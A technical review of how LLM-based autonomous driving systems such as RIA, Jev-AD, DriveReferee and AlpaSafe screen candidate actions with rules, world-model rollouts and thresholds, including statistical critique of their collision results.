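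Instead of picking the best candidate in a group, a system can require any candidate to meet a set standard. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a driving system that does this. Fixed rules score each trajectory on collisions, drivable area, time to collision, lane keeping and progress. The system executes a trajectory only if its score exceeds a threshold and it passes further checks, such as whether it follows the route. If none of the driving model's proposals qualifies, a vision-language model picks another manoeuvre, such as braking, creeping forward, passing an obstacle or reversing. The system checks the new trajectory with the same rules and reports any problems to the vision-language model, which can then adjust the manoeuvre or try another. In tests, the system avoided some collisions by stopping, because it found no acceptable way to continue.

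A threshold can reject every candidate, so the system needs a fallback. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) uses a fixed sequence of fallbacks. The robot first tries a braking manoeuvre that its designers have verified in advance for all its intended operating conditions. If that fails, it backs up to the last state that offered an acceptable action, then searches again with more candidates, and finally asks a human operator to take over. The paper argues that developers should report how often the robot needs these fallbacks alongside its collision rate, because a robot that is safe only through constant stopping isn't useful. Sun and colleagues do not report how often RIA's hard rules take over.

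*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) shows how much the fallback can matter, using an experiment with simulated robot arms. A robot policy proposed several short movements, and a filter used an exact copy of the simulator to predict whether each would break a safety limit, for example by pushing the wrong object or pressing too hard. If the policy's default movement was unsafe, the filter compared 15 others. If those were unsafe too, its fallback was to try lifting the arm, either straight up or away from the nearest object.

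More candidates often didn't help. In two sets of tasks, all 64 candidates were unsafe at 43% and 44% of the decisions where the default was unsafe. Bolla also tried a simpler filter that switched from an unsafe default to the lifting movements without comparing the other candidates. For the main policy, its safety rate was within 0.8 and 3.5 percentage points of the full filter's.

This suggests that a braking candidate with its own rollout might help RIA more than a finer choice between three kinds of acceleration. The comparison is limited, because a robot arm can usually lift away from a table with little risk, whereas braking hard on a motorway may itself cause a collision.

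### Describing the outcomes in words

Jev-AD leaves the final choice to the decision model, which reads a short phrase about each action. The phrase covers whether and when the car would collide, its shortest time to collision with the vehicle ahead or behind, and its final lane and speed. The end of a merging ramp counts as an obstacle ahead. Code labels dangerous actions COLLISION or DANGER. The 1.5-second limit for DANGER comes from a US Federal Highway Administration model that counts any shorter time to collision as a traffic conflict.

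Jev's instruction forbids it to choose an action with either mark when a safe one exists. Among the safe actions, it should choose the one that best matches the passenger's request. In an example from Qu and colleagues, a passenger on a ramp asks the car to hurry. Turning left would lead to a collision, and accelerating would leave 0.8 seconds to the end of the ramp, so Jev keeps its present speed and lane.

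Jev can still choose a forbidden action, because the software doesn't enforce the instruction. In the merging tests, it followed the instruction in 98.7% of the decisions where a safe action existed, and on a roundabout in 99.4%. A hard filter that blocked forbidden actions would raise both figures to 100%, and Qu and colleagues list one as future work. But it would have changed the choice in only one of Jev-AD's 12 merging collisions. In eight of the others, the car was trapped near the end of the ramp and the world model had marked every action as dangerous for several decisions in a row, so a filter would have had no safe action to select.

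The outcome also depends on how well the decision model chooses among the remaining options. Qu and colleagues gave the same predictions to GPT-4o-mini, and the danger marks kept it, like Jev, out of most collisions in the merging tests. But GPT-4o-mini mostly ignored the passenger's requests to stop, averaging 20.1 metres per second after them, compared with 4.0 for Jev.

A fixed threshold also makes false alarms a problem. On the roundabout, Qu and colleagues tested Jev with constant-velocity prediction, which assumes that the car behind won't slow down. After a passenger asked to stop, this method marked slowing down as a rear-end danger in 87% of decisions. Jev therefore kept avoiding it and took 8.3 seconds to stop, compared with 2.2 seconds when using the learned world model.

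The right threshold also depends on how good the predictions are. Recorded drivers are harder to predict than simulated ones, so in replayed motorway traffic Qu and colleagues subtracted 1 second from each predicted time to collision. An action then needed a predicted time of at least 2.5 seconds before the subtraction to avoid the DANGER mark. The adjustment would not change a ranking of the actions, but it changes which ones the instruction allows.

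### Applying fixed rules to a predicted map

DriveReferee, which checks trajectories against a predicted map, uses a threshold to decide when to look for an alternative and a ranking to choose one. The driving model first produces a single plan. The system counts the plan's rule violations and measures its smallest clearance from other vehicles and the road edge. If there is any violation, or the clearance is 0.4 metres or less, the system generates a second plan, which happened in about a third of the scenes.

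The system replaces the original plan only if the new one has fewer violations, or the same number and at least 0.4 metres more clearance. This rule avoids switching over trivial differences. Yu and colleagues describe the clearances as a way to compare plans on the same map and state explicitly that they are not safety certificates. If both plans are bad, the car still executes one, because this design has no emergency fallback.

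Across 12,146 NAVSIM scenes, this selection removed collisions or road departures in 53 scenes and introduced them in 9. Most of the new failures occurred where the predicted map differed from the geometry that the official evaluator uses.

The trained network that did no better than these rules chose the same plan as they did in 83.4% of scenes, but replaced the original plan 1.4 times as often. In a separate test with a larger sampling budget, Yu and colleagues varied the amount of training data. The network did not improve the driving score when trained on 5% of the 66,385 labelled examples. It improved the score by 0.33 points when trained on half of them and by 0.27 when trained on all of them, while the fixed rules improved it by 0.35 without any labelled examples.

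The test somewhat favours written rules, because NAVSIM uses similar geometric rules to determine whether a plan fails. A network trained on NAVSIM's labels is therefore learning to approximate a formula that the written rules already provide. A network might be more useful if the labels captured something harder to write down, such as whether a human driver would find a manoeuvre alarming. The predicted map also leaves out any reaction to the car, and testing on NAVSIM can't reveal this weakness.

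The same rules helped more in training than during driving. When Yu and colleagues used them to pick good and bad examples for training the driving model, its score rose by 0.92 points, compared with 0.30 from selection alone. After that training, selection during driving brought no measurable further gain with the predicted map and a gain of 0.08 points with the true map. Selection may therefore help less as driving models improve, though it can still catch errors that training has missed.

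### Scoring candidates without a rollout

A system can also use a trained network to score each candidate directly, without rollouts. *AlpaSafe* (Wang, Guo and Shi, 2026) does this for Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model with 10 billion parameters that proposes eight trajectories at each decision. While generating them, the model builds an internal representation of the scene. AlpaSafe combines the final piece of that representation, a list of 4,096 numbers, with each trajectory. A network with 1.7 million parameters then estimates the trajectory's collision risk, its risk of leaving the road, and how well it will do compared with the other seven.

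A written rule chooses the trajectory. It first removes any trajectory if another is at least as good on both risks, collision and leaving the road, and better on at least one. Suppose A scores 1 for collision and 6 for leaving the road, B scores 2 and 3, and C scores 3 and 7, where lower is safer. The rule removes C because A is better on both. A and B remain, and the rule picks the one with the better predicted overall result. On average, about two of the eight trajectories remain after the removal step.

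The rule has no threshold and always keeps at least one trajectory, so AlpaSafe never needs a fallback. The drawback is that it can never reject all eight, and it can keep a very risky one. For example, it keeps the trajectory with the lowest collision risk, even if the margin is tiny and that trajectory is very likely to leave the road. Wang and colleagues state that surviving the comparison does not guarantee safety.

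To train the network, the researchers ran all 12,600 trajectories in a simulator and recorded the outcomes. The training data therefore include the results of different actions taken from the same moment, as Jev-AD's do. In the tests, the network judged only scenes it had not trained on. Across 525 scenes with three decisions each, the car caused a collision or left the road in 4.93% of cases with AlpaSafe, compared with 6.41% when it took Alpamayo's first proposal and 6.10% when it took one at random.

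The selection takes 0.75 milliseconds, whereas simulating a single trajectory takes about 111 seconds. But that simulator is much slower than a compact world model. Jev-AD's world model predicts the results of all its actions in 124 milliseconds.

Wang and colleagues call the results exploratory. They adopted the selection rule after analysing earlier outcomes from the same scenes, so it may work better on these scenes than on others. They also tested AlpaSafe by looking up recorded outcomes for fixed sets of trajectories, without letting it make successive decisions while driving. The improvement over Alpamayo's first proposal holds for collisions and road departures combined, but the fall in collisions alone was too small to rule out chance.

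Another test raises doubts about how much AlpaSafe uses the scene. When the researchers replaced the scene information with zeros and retrained the network, the combined failure rate rose by 0.72 percentage points to about 5.65%, still below the 6.41% for the first proposal. A network that received only the shapes of the trajectories therefore achieved about half of the improvement. Some trajectories, such as sharp turns at speed, are probably risky almost anywhere, and the network can learn to avoid them without information about where the other cars are.

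Bolla found the opposite shortcut in the robot experiment, where networks trained to predict danger had mostly learned to recognise dangerous situations. When Bolla pooled cases from many situations, the networks scored up to 0.864 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but a network that saw only the situation, and not the proposed movement, also scored 0.864. When the networks had to compare 16 movements from the same starting point, as a selector must, they scored only 0.551 to 0.560.

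A shortage of suitable training data may be part of the reason. Only 1,641 of the 46,202 decisions in Bolla's training data had both safe and unsafe candidates, and a network can learn to tell the two apart only from such decisions. AlpaSafe chose the best of the eight trajectories, or one equally good, 34.8% of the time, compared with 23.8% for a random choice. A better trajectory was still available in about two-thirds of decisions.

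### What should be learned and what can be a rule

The system has to learn to predict what other road users will do, including how they will respond to the car, because nobody can write a short formula for whether the driver behind will brake. Without privileged state, it also has to learn to recognise the road and the vehicles from its sensors. Once it has predicted positions, it can use ordinary geometry to check whether two vehicles overlap or the car has crossed a line. Yu and colleagues' comparison gives good reason to leave these checks to written rules.

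A written rule does not make up for poor predictions. Bolla tested a rule that ranked the robot's movements by the planned distance between the gripper and other objects, and it did no better than the trained networks. The rule considered only the planned path, while many of the safety limits concerned what happened on contact, such as how far an object moved. Even the exact simulator chose poorly when Bolla gave it slightly wrong object positions. In one set of tasks, with a typical error of 2.35 millimetres, it still recognised nearly all decisions with an unsafe default, but its success at picking a safe alternative fell from 100% to 61%. Millimetre errors matter less on roads, but the same problem arises whenever the prediction error is as large as the difference between the candidates.

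Rules also contain judgements that geometry can't settle. RIA's 3 metres and Jev-AD's 1.5 seconds are choices about how much margin is enough, and developers could reasonably choose other values or learn them from data. Writing them as explicit numbers lets other people check them. A reader can find the missing stop-line term in RIA, the ties on an open road and the problem with closing speed with a few lines of arithmetic. Finding equivalent gaps in AlpaSafe's network would take a great many test cases, and fixing them would probably mean retraining it.

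The language model is best used to choose among actions that have already passed the safety rules, because that choice depends on what the passenger wants and is hard to express as a formula. To work this way, RIA would roll out braking alongside whatever template the language model proposes, remove candidates that fail a hard limit based on both distance and closing speed, and choose among the rest by progress or the passenger's request. If no candidate passes, the system could execute the least dangerous one, judging braking on its own rollout like the others. The braking rollouts are the only new predictions the world model would need to make.

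## How does the chosen action become steering and braking, and is it physically possible?

Once RIA has picked a sub-action, it changes the settings of Traffic Manager, the software that drives background vehicles in CARLA, and Traffic Manager then drives the car. RIA does not output steering, throttle or brake commands itself. It uses the rollouts to compare candidates but does not send the predicted path to the controller. Traffic Manager receives an instruction such as "change lane left, 3 km/h faster" and works out its own path.

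CARLA's manual *Traffic Manager* describes how the software controls each vehicle in stages. It plots a path along the lane, checks for other vehicles whose paths overlap with that path, checks for traffic lights and stop signs, and then computes the controls with a PID controller. This standard method corrects an error based on its current size, its accumulated total and how fast it is changing. If the car is 5 km/h below its target speed, the controller adds throttle, then eases off as the difference shrinks.

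Most of RIA's sub-actions change the target speed, and a lane-change template also switches the target lane. Sun and colleagues do not say whether the brake limit in the soft "stop" still applies if Traffic Manager detects a hazard and calls for full braking.

The manual describes the speed setting as a percentage of the speed limit, whereas RIA's lane-change steps are in km/h. If RIA uses that setting, it has to convert them. A 3 km/h step is 6 percentage points where the limit is 50 km/h and 10 points where it is 30 km/h. The "speed up" steps have no stated unit. If they are also in km/h, the soft and hard versions differ by only 0.75 km/h, or about 0.2 metres per second.

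### The risk score and its three modes

Sun and colleagues also adjust Traffic Manager according to a risk score, which is separate from the cost that ranks the candidates. Four measurements from the world model each add points:

| Measurement | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap to the vehicle ahead | below 10 m | below 6 m | below 3 m |
| Time to collision ahead | below 4.0 s | below 2.5 s | below 1.5 s |
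| Distance to a static obstacle ahead | below 8 m | below 4 m | – |
| Normalised lane offset | above 1.1 | above 1.3 | – |

The total selects one of three modes:

| Mode | Points | Following distance | Speed | Lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 0–2 | 1.8 m | as the template sets it | as the template sets them |
| Medium risk | 3–4 | 3.0 m | at least 15% lower | restricted |
| High risk | 5 or more | 5.0 m | at least 30% lower | random ones disabled |

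Suppose the car is 7 metres behind another vehicle and travelling at 10 metres per second, while the vehicle ahead is travelling at 6.8 metres per second. The gap adds 1 point. The car is closing at 3.2 metres per second, so the time to collision is about 2.2 seconds, which adds 2 more points. With 3 points, Traffic Manager goes into medium-risk mode, with a following distance of 3 metres and a speed reduction of at least 15%.

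The target speed depends on what the 15% is measured from. If it means 15% below the present speed, the car slows to 8.5 metres per second. If it means 15% below the speed limit, as in Traffic Manager's own setting, the target on a 50 km/h road is 11.8 metres per second, which is faster than the car is already going. If the 30% cut in high-risk mode is also measured from the limit, it would only bring the car down to 70% of the limit, which is Traffic Manager's default speed for any vehicle.

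The car would probably slow down anyway, because Traffic Manager has its own rules for vehicles ahead. In CARLA's *MotionPlanStage.cpp* (2026), the source code for computing the controls, a car this close to a slower vehicle in its path targets that vehicle's speed. In the example, the target becomes 6.8 metres per second in both low-risk and medium-risk mode. This code is newer than version 0.9.15, which Sun and colleagues used, so details may differ.

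The fixed thresholds also produce odd results. A car 12 metres behind stopped traffic and approaching at 10 metres per second would hit it in 1.2 seconds, but it gets 3 points for time to collision and none for the gap. This puts it in the same medium-risk mode as the much less urgent example above, unless RIA's rule for imminent collisions takes over first. If the time to collision in that earlier example rose from 2.2 to 2.6 seconds, the total would fall to 2 and the following distance would drop to 1.8 metres. Sun and colleagues don't describe anything that would stop the mode from switching back and forth when a measurement fluctuates around a threshold.

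All the points come from what is ahead of the car or from its position in the lane. A vehicle approaching fast from behind in the next lane adds no points, so the controller can be in low-risk mode when the car starts a dangerous lane change.

### Is 1.8 metres below the critical distance?

RIA's cost function treats any predicted distance below 3 metres as critical, yet its low-risk mode sets the following distance to 1.8 metres. Whether these conflict depends on how RIA measures distance. Traffic Manager uses the gap between the vehicles' outlines. CARLA's code for detecting collision hazards, *CollisionStage.cpp*, subtracts the following distance from that gap to find how much room is left. Traffic Manager brakes fully when less than CARLA's critical margin of 0.2 metres remains. It therefore brakes fully when the gap falls below 2.0 metres if the following distance is 1.8 metres, or below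 3.2 metres if it is 3 metres.

Sun and colleagues do not define their own distances so precisely. They do write that the scoring and the controller's adjustments use the same state variables, which suggests that RIA measures both the same way. There are two possibilities:

- If RIA also measures from outline to outline, the settings conflict. A car following at 1.8 metres would incur the flat penalty of 100 on every candidate, and the hard rule would make it brake. In practice it would rarely get that close, because a gap below 3 metres adds 3 points and ends low-risk mode. The following distance then jumps to 3 metres, and Traffic Manager brakes fully because the gap is already below 3.2. A car rolling gently up to a queue could get a sudden jolt at the end.
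- If RIA measures from centre to centre, there is no conflict. Two cars 4.5 metres long with 1.8 metres between them have centres 6.3 metres apart, which costs 2.89 and is not critical. But a rear-end collision would then happen before the distance fell to 3 metres.

In the first case the 1.8-metre setting has almost no effect, and in the second the 3-metre limit fails in the situation where it matters most. Measuring all distances between outlines and raising the low-risk following distance above 3.2 metres would fix both problems.

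### When the car does something other than the predicted action

The rollout shows what would happen if the car carried out a candidate action, but Traffic Manager may carry out a different one. In the 2026 code, Traffic Manager lowers the target speed before bends, traffic lights and stop signs, so a hard "speed up" just before a bend can result in braking. It also stops the car from entering a junction if slow traffic blocks the exit.

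How much this matters depends on which actions the world model was trained on. Sun and colleagues write that the action in the training data is either the low-level control signal or the setting of a sub-action, but they don't say which they used for the final system. If the model learned from settings while Traffic Manager was driving, its predictions would include Traffic Manager's usual reactions, such as slowing for a bend. If it learned from pedal and steering values, a rollout of "speed up" would show the car accelerating even where Traffic Manager would brake.

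The difference could easily exceed the model's average error of 0.85 metres after one second. If the rollout assumes the car accelerates at 1 metre per second squared but Traffic Manager brakes at 3, the car ends up 2 metres behind its predicted position in that time. The risk modes add to the problem because RIA does not appear to run new rollouts after a mode changes the speed.

The controller is usually more cautious than the rollout, which makes the car safer than predicted, but there are two exceptions. First, braking harder than predicted is dangerous if another vehicle is close behind, and none of the rollouts cover that risk. Second, the language model may choose to move left because the vehicle ahead is braking, but the medium-risk mode's restriction may block the lane change. The car then stays behind the braking vehicle, although all three of its rollouts were based on it leaving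 the lane.

Traffic Manager can also make unsafe lane changes. CARLA documents a command that forces a lane change and ignores possible collisions. Sun and colleagues do not name the command they use, but if it is this one, the rollouts are the main protection against moving into an occupied lane. Outside junctions, Traffic Manager's hazard check covers only vehicles in front, so it would not stop the car from pulling out in front of a faster one. In RIA's tests, Traffic Manager also drives the background traffic, so the vehicle behind would normally brake, though a human driver might not.

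Sun and colleagues do not report how often the executed action differed from the predicted one. They could find out by comparing the position predicted for the chosen candidate with the car's actual position one second later.

Jev-AD has less of this problem in its tests because its actions are highway-env's own commands, which the simulator carries out in a fixed way. In simulated traffic, the median error in predicting the car's own position two seconds ahead was only 7 centimetres. Each rollout assumes that the car applies the candidate action for half a second, then keeps its lane and target speed for the remaining 1.5 seconds. Jev decides again after half a second, so the later part of the rollout shows what would happen if the car took no further action. Qu and colleagues list relying on the simulator's low-level control as a limitation, and a real car would need a controller whose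 behaviour the world model had also learned.

### Feedback to the language model

After each action, RIA stores a short record in the language model's memory and includes it in the next prompt. In the published algorithm, the record contains the template, the executed sub-action, a summary of what happened and the best safety score among the candidates. If the rule for imminent collisions fired before any rollouts, the record contains a label indicating this instead of the score.

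This record leaves out useful information. In the earlier "speed up" example, the algorithm would record the soft version with a score of −2.25, but not that the hard version would have come dangerously close to another vehicle. If the second hard rule overrides the choice and brakes, the record pairs the braking with the score of a candidate the car never executed.

Sun and colleagues also give the example feedback message "predicted side-collision under candidate lane-change; chose mild brake". It is more informative because it gives the language model a reason to stop proposing the lane change. But it does not fit the rest of the design, because the lane-change candidates do not include mild braking and the only override they specify is immediate braking.

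RIA sends feedback to the language model only after acting on its decision, so the feedback comes too late to improve that decision. The language model may not be able to change its choice until a risky lane change has begun. In the 2023 design that paired GPT-4 with a predictive controller, by contrast, the language model had to choose again before the car moved.

The lesson is also temporary, because the researchers do not retrain the language model, and the record eventually drops out of its short memory. This is mostly sensible for traffic, since a lane change that was dangerous a second ago may be safe now, and a long list of old warnings could make the car too timid. Sun and colleagues did not test RIA with rollouts but without feedback, so the benefit of the feedback is unknown.

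Jev-AD's decision model receives new predictions for every action each time, so the system does not use a record of past checks in this way. While a lane-change request is active, Jev also estimates the probability that the car has completed it, and the system drops the request once that probability reaches 50%. This prevents one request from causing a series of lane changes.

### Three meanings of "feasible"

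Sun and colleagues present RIA as a way to check that the language model's decision is physically feasible. That word can mean three different things:

- The vehicle can follow the path, given its steering, engine, brakes and tyres.
- The controller will follow the path.
- The path is clear of other road users.

RIA's cost function mostly checks whether the path is clear and has no term for acceleration, steering angle or grip. The controller's behaviour is separate from this check, as the blocked lane change shows.

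The short list of actions is the main protection against impossible manoeuvres. The language model cannot select a right-angle turn at motorway speed, because no template describes one. Traffic Manager then converts the chosen action into pedal and steering values within the car's range. A language model that wrote its own trajectory could easily produce one that no car could follow, but RIA's design rules this out before the world model runs.

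The world model can itself make physically impossible predictions, because nothing forces its learned updates to obey the laws of motion. For example, a rollout might show the car stopping from 15 metres per second in one second. That requires a deceleration of about one and a half times gravity, more than ordinary tyres can provide. The rollout would wrongly show a comfortable gap to the vehicle ahead, so the scoring would favour that candidate. A few lines of code could compute the acceleration implied by each rollout and reject any that exceeds a set limit.

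Jev-AD's bicycle model avoids part of this problem by keeping each path kinematically consistent, which means that position, heading and speed agree with one another at every step. It does not guarantee that the tyres can hold the road. In a simple bicycle model, the sideways acceleration in a turn is

$$a_{\text{side}} = \frac{v^2 \tan\delta}{L}$$

where $v$ is the speed, $\delta$ the steering angle and $L$ the distance between the axles. At 20 metres per second, with a steering angle of 10 degrees and 2.7 metres between the axles, the result is 26 metres per second squared. Ordinary tyres on a dry road manage roughly 8 to 10, so a real car would slide long before that. At this speed the practical limit is a steering angle of 3 or 4 degrees. The bicycle model would still draw the tight curve.

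The same applies to braking. In the replayed motorway tests, Jev-AD's "slower" action brakes at 5 metres per second squared. That needs a friction coefficient of at least 0.51, which a dry road provides but an icy one does not. The bicycle model also does not include the car's mass, so a heavy load or a trailer would not change its predictions. None of this could show up in the simulated tests, because Jev-AD predicts the car's motion with the same bicycle model that highway-env uses to simulate it.

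CARLA simulates tyre friction, and RIA's world model can learn its effects from the driving data. But the model's input state contains no measure of grip, so it could detect a slippery road only from the car's recent motion. Driving in CARLA's rain would not test whether it can do so. According to CARLA's *Python API reference*, the weather settings change only the camera images, and researchers have to lower the tyres' friction separately.

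### Handing the decision to a planner

*Open-Ended Instruction Realization with LLM-Enabled Multi-Planner Scheduling in Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a more explicit link between the language model's decision and the controls. The language model receives a passenger's request in everyday language, such as "I feel unsafe", along with a text description of the traffic. It turns the request into a sequence drawn from five basic behaviours: keep lane, change left, change right, accelerate and brake. It then writes a short program that runs the sequence and sets the conditions for each switch. For example, the program might switch from braking to a right lane change once the gap exceeds 20 metres.

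Each behaviour has its own planner, which uses model predictive control with an explicit vehicle model to produce a trajectory. A linear quadratic regulator then computes the steering and acceleration that keep the car close to that trajectory without abrupt inputs. The regulator therefore tracks the path that the planner checked, whereas Traffic Manager never receives RIA's predicted path. Some tracking error remains, but the car does not silently switch to another manoeuvre.

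Liu and colleagues tested the design in nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded city driving, on 1,050 pairs of instructions and traffic scenes. The design carried out 84% of the instructions and finished 99% of the scenarios without a collision. A comparison system, in which the language model repeatedly picked a planner during the drive, carried out 51% and avoided collisions in 92%. That system sometimes failed to account for its earlier actions and made redundant lane changes. The collision figures are only a rough guide to real safety, since replaying the human driver's recorded path counted as collision-free in just 86% of scenarios.

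Safety depends partly on whether the language model's program chooses the right planner at the right time, because a planner can produce a smooth trajectory that the car is able to follow and still hit something. The researchers argue that the design is safe even when the language model makes a mistake, since every executed action comes from a planner with safety constraints, but their own results weaken this argument. When they ran the acceleration planner alone, ignoring the instruction, it avoided collisions in 57% of scenarios, compared with 99% for the braking planner alone.

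The vehicle model enforces only the limits it contains, so a purely kinematic model would allow the same impossible 10-degree turn. The design also has no learned world model to predict how the driver behind will respond to each option. RIA and this design could therefore complement each other. A planner would turn each candidate action into a trajectory within the vehicle's limits, the world model would predict how traffic reacts to it, and the tracking controller would follow the best-scoring trajectory. If the planner found no workable trajectory for a manoeuvre, the system could drop that manoeuvre before running a rollout.

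## How much does screening reduce collisions in tests?

Sun and colleagues ran RIA for 1,000 episodes in CARLA. Each episode placed the car at a random point in one of several simulated towns and gave it a random destination. Traffic Manager drove 30 other vehicles, and eight pedestrians moved around the town. Every method had access to the same privileged state. The researchers compared RIA with three alternatives:

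- RIA without the world model, which keeps the language model and the list of actions but runs no rollouts.
- Traffic Manager driving the car by itself.
- MADA, an earlier language-model driver from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Driving Style Alignment for LLM-powered Driver Agent*.

| Measure | RIA | RIA without the world model | Traffic Manager | MADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of route completed | 80.05% | 61.21% | 46.47% | 21.88% |
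| Episodes that reached the goal | 51.10% | 30.20% | 13.40% | 22.40% |
| Episodes with a collision | 0.20% | 0.40% | 16.00% | 53.00% |
| Red-light violations per route | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Stop-sign violations per route | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Off-road events per route | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 1.71 |
| Hard-brake events per route | 24.58 | 207.41 | 33.80 | 289.40 |
| High-jerk events per route | 54.77 | 87.85 | 181.87 | 158.62 |
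| Mean absolute jerk | 31.21 | 97.43 | 72.80 | 51.30 |

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, so a high value means an uncomfortable ride.

### Two collisions against four

The collision rate with the world model was half the rate without it (2 against 4 collisions, each in 1,000 episodes), but this difference could easily be due to chance. If the world model had no effect and the six collisions fell at random between the two sets of episodes, a split at least this uneven would occur about 69% of the time (two-sided p = 0.69). The 95% confidence interval for the rate with the world model is 0.02% to 0.72%, which includes the 0.40% rate without it.

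RIA also completed about 31% more of its routes, which gave it more opportunities to crash. Allowing for the extra distance lowers the p-value only to about 0.4. If the true rates were 0.40% and 0.20%, the researchers would need nearly 12,000 episodes per system for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Even a test with no collisions would have left the true collision rate uncertain. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the side effects of medical treatments, gives the rule of three: if an event never occurs in *n* trials, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/*n*. With no collisions in 1,000 episodes, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or one collision in 333 episodes.

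These figures apply only to fairly light traffic like that in the test. Yang and colleagues had put 60 vehicles and 60 pedestrians in a single CARLA town, twice as many vehicles and more than seven times as many pedestrians as Sun and colleagues used. There were only four collisions in 1,000 episodes without the world model, so adding it could prevent very few.

### Gains in progress and comfort

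The gains in progress are much too large to be due to chance. The car reached its goal in 511 episodes with the world model and 302 without it, a difference of 20.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 17 to 25). It also got further without a detectable rise in collisions, which is an achievement because a car can easily avoid collisions by hardly moving.

Hard braking fell by 88%, from about 207 events per route without the world model to 25 with it. Traffic Manager by itself braked hard only 34 times per route, so much of the improvement came from removing a problem that plain Traffic Manager didn't have. Sun and colleagues do not say how hard the car must brake for an event to count.

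Stop-sign violations, however, rose from 0.01 to 0.09 per route, and the extra distance explains only a small part of the increase. RIA's cost function has no term for stop lines, but that can't fully explain the rise because the version without the world model had no such term either. Perhaps that version drove so hesitantly that it seldom ran a stop sign. Sun and colleagues do not comment on the increase.

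RIA also left the road about once every five routes, roughly a hundred times as often as it had an episode with a collision. On a real road, many of those departures could end in a crash with a tree or a parked car. RIA collided in two episodes but failed to reach its goal in 489. Collisions can explain at most two of those failures, and Sun and colleagues do not report what caused the rest.

### The comparison removes more than the screening

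Sun and colleagues conclude that checking actions with the world model is the main source of RIA's gains. Their comparison cannot show this, because removing the world model changes at least three things at once:

- The system no longer uses rollouts to choose among the sub-actions.
- Traffic Manager no longer receives the four measurements that set its risk mode, such as the gap to the vehicle ahead.
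- The language model no longer receives feedback about predicted dangers.

The second change could explain much of the difference in progress. Sun and colleagues write that without these risk cues, Traffic Manager tends to choose relatively conservative actions. Screening is a less likely explanation for the 19-percentage-point difference in route completion, because it picks the lowest-risk version from a few similar sub-actions and doesn't reward progress.

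A cleaner test would keep the measurements and the feedback but always execute the middle sub-action, whatever the rollouts predicted. Any difference from full RIA would then come from the selection. Sun and colleagues did not run this test.

### The weak baselines

Most of the 15.8-point gap between RIA's collision rate and Traffic Manager's 16% comes from parts of the system other than the world model, such as the language model's choice of manoeuvre. Without the world model, RIA's collision rate was already 0.40%, which is 15.6 points below Traffic Manager's.

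Traffic Manager's results are also odd. It ran 0.75 red lights per route, although it normally stops at them. It reached the goal in only 13.4% of episodes, possibly because it wasn't set to drive there. According to CARLA's manual, vehicles under Traffic Manager have no destination by default and turn at random. Sun and colleagues do not say whether they gave it the route.

MADA is a poor safety baseline because Yang and colleagues designed it to imitate driving styles. They interviewed 24 people about a drive they had just completed, then used examples from cautious and risky drivers to influence how GPT-4 drove. In the original tests, the full method had 0.73 collisions per kilometre with the cautious examples and 4.78 with the risky ones. Those tests covered only about 1.5 kilometres per condition, and the researchers had made other road users more prone to sudden manoeuvres. Sun and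 colleagues do not say which style they used, and the choice could change the collision rate severalfold. They also let each baseline keep its own low-level controller, so the comparison with MADA is between complete systems.

Two of MADA's results seem inconsistent. It reached the goal in 22.40% of episodes but completed only 21.88% of the route on average. If each arrival counts as 100% completion, the average should be at least 22.40%, even if the car never moved in the other episodes. Perhaps the car could "arrive" by getting close to the goal without finishing the route, but Sun and colleagues don't say so.

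### Jev-AD's tests

Qu and colleagues provide much stronger evidence that giving a decision model the predicted consequences of its actions prevents collisions. Their main test used 50 simulated merging scenes, each with one car starting on a two-lane road, another on the ramp, and five other vehicles around them. They ran every scene with five instructions: no request, hurry, drive gently, stop, and ram the next car. They counted the two merging cars separately, which gave 500 results per method. A second test replayed recorded traffic from two California motorways in 100 scenes, with one controlled car in each and the same five instructions.

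All versions used the same decision model, Jev. In the baseline, Jev read the scene description from KoMA, an earlier language-model driving system, and received no predictions. In the other versions, it read the predicted consequences of each action.

| What Jev received | Collisions in merging (95% interval) | Collisions in replayed traffic (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Scene description only | 26.0% (20.0–32.6) | 48.2% (44.8–51.6) |
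| Constant-velocity predictions | 2.8% (0.8–5.2) | 1.8% (0.4–3.6) |
| World-model predictions | 2.4% (0.6–4.8) | 2.8% (1.4–4.4) |
| Predictions from a copy of the simulator | 2.0% (0.6–3.6) | 0% (0–0.7) |

With the world model, collisions fell from 130 to 12 in merging and from 241 to 14 in replayed traffic. Chance cannot explain differences this large. Qu and colleagues accounted for the same scene appearing several times, which makes the intervals for merging wider than 500 independent results would give. Nine of the 12 merging collisions occurred in three scenes.

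Slower driving does not explain the improvement in merging. When passengers made no request, the cars averaged 19.2 metres per second with the world model and 20.1 with the scene description. When passengers asked them to hurry, the cars were slightly faster with the world model, averaging 26.7 compared with 25.8. In replayed traffic, the car with the world model was slower after a request to hurry, at 8.5 metres per second compared with 11.2, but the faster car crashed in nearly half of all episodes, mostly by accelerating into slower traffic.

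The baseline is somewhat weak, since Jev cannot reason in writing. KoMA's own agent can, but it did no better. It collided in 33.7% of results on the 30 scenes where the researchers tested it, compared with 0.7% for Jev-AD. However, KoMA's agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model. Qu and colleagues also tested GPT-6-luna, a newer reasoning model, which collided in 0.6% of results when given the world model's predictions. They didn't test it with the scene description alone, so a stronger language model might gain less from screening.

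### Constant-velocity prediction did about as well

The learned world model did not prevent more collisions than constant-velocity prediction. In merging, only the constant-velocity version collided in 8 cases, and only the world-model version collided in 6. In replayed traffic, the counts were 5 and 10, which favours constant-velocity prediction. Neither difference is distinguishable from chance (p is about 0.8 and 0.3, before allowing for repeated scenes).

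Most of the benefit therefore came from giving Jev consequences it could compare. Both versions do the arithmetic for Jev and mark the dangerous actions. Current speeds are enough to detect many dangerous situations, such as closing in on a slower vehicle.

Constant-velocity prediction assumes the driver behind never brakes, so it tends to overstate the danger of slowing down. This can prevent some collisions, but it also stops the car from doing what the passenger asked.

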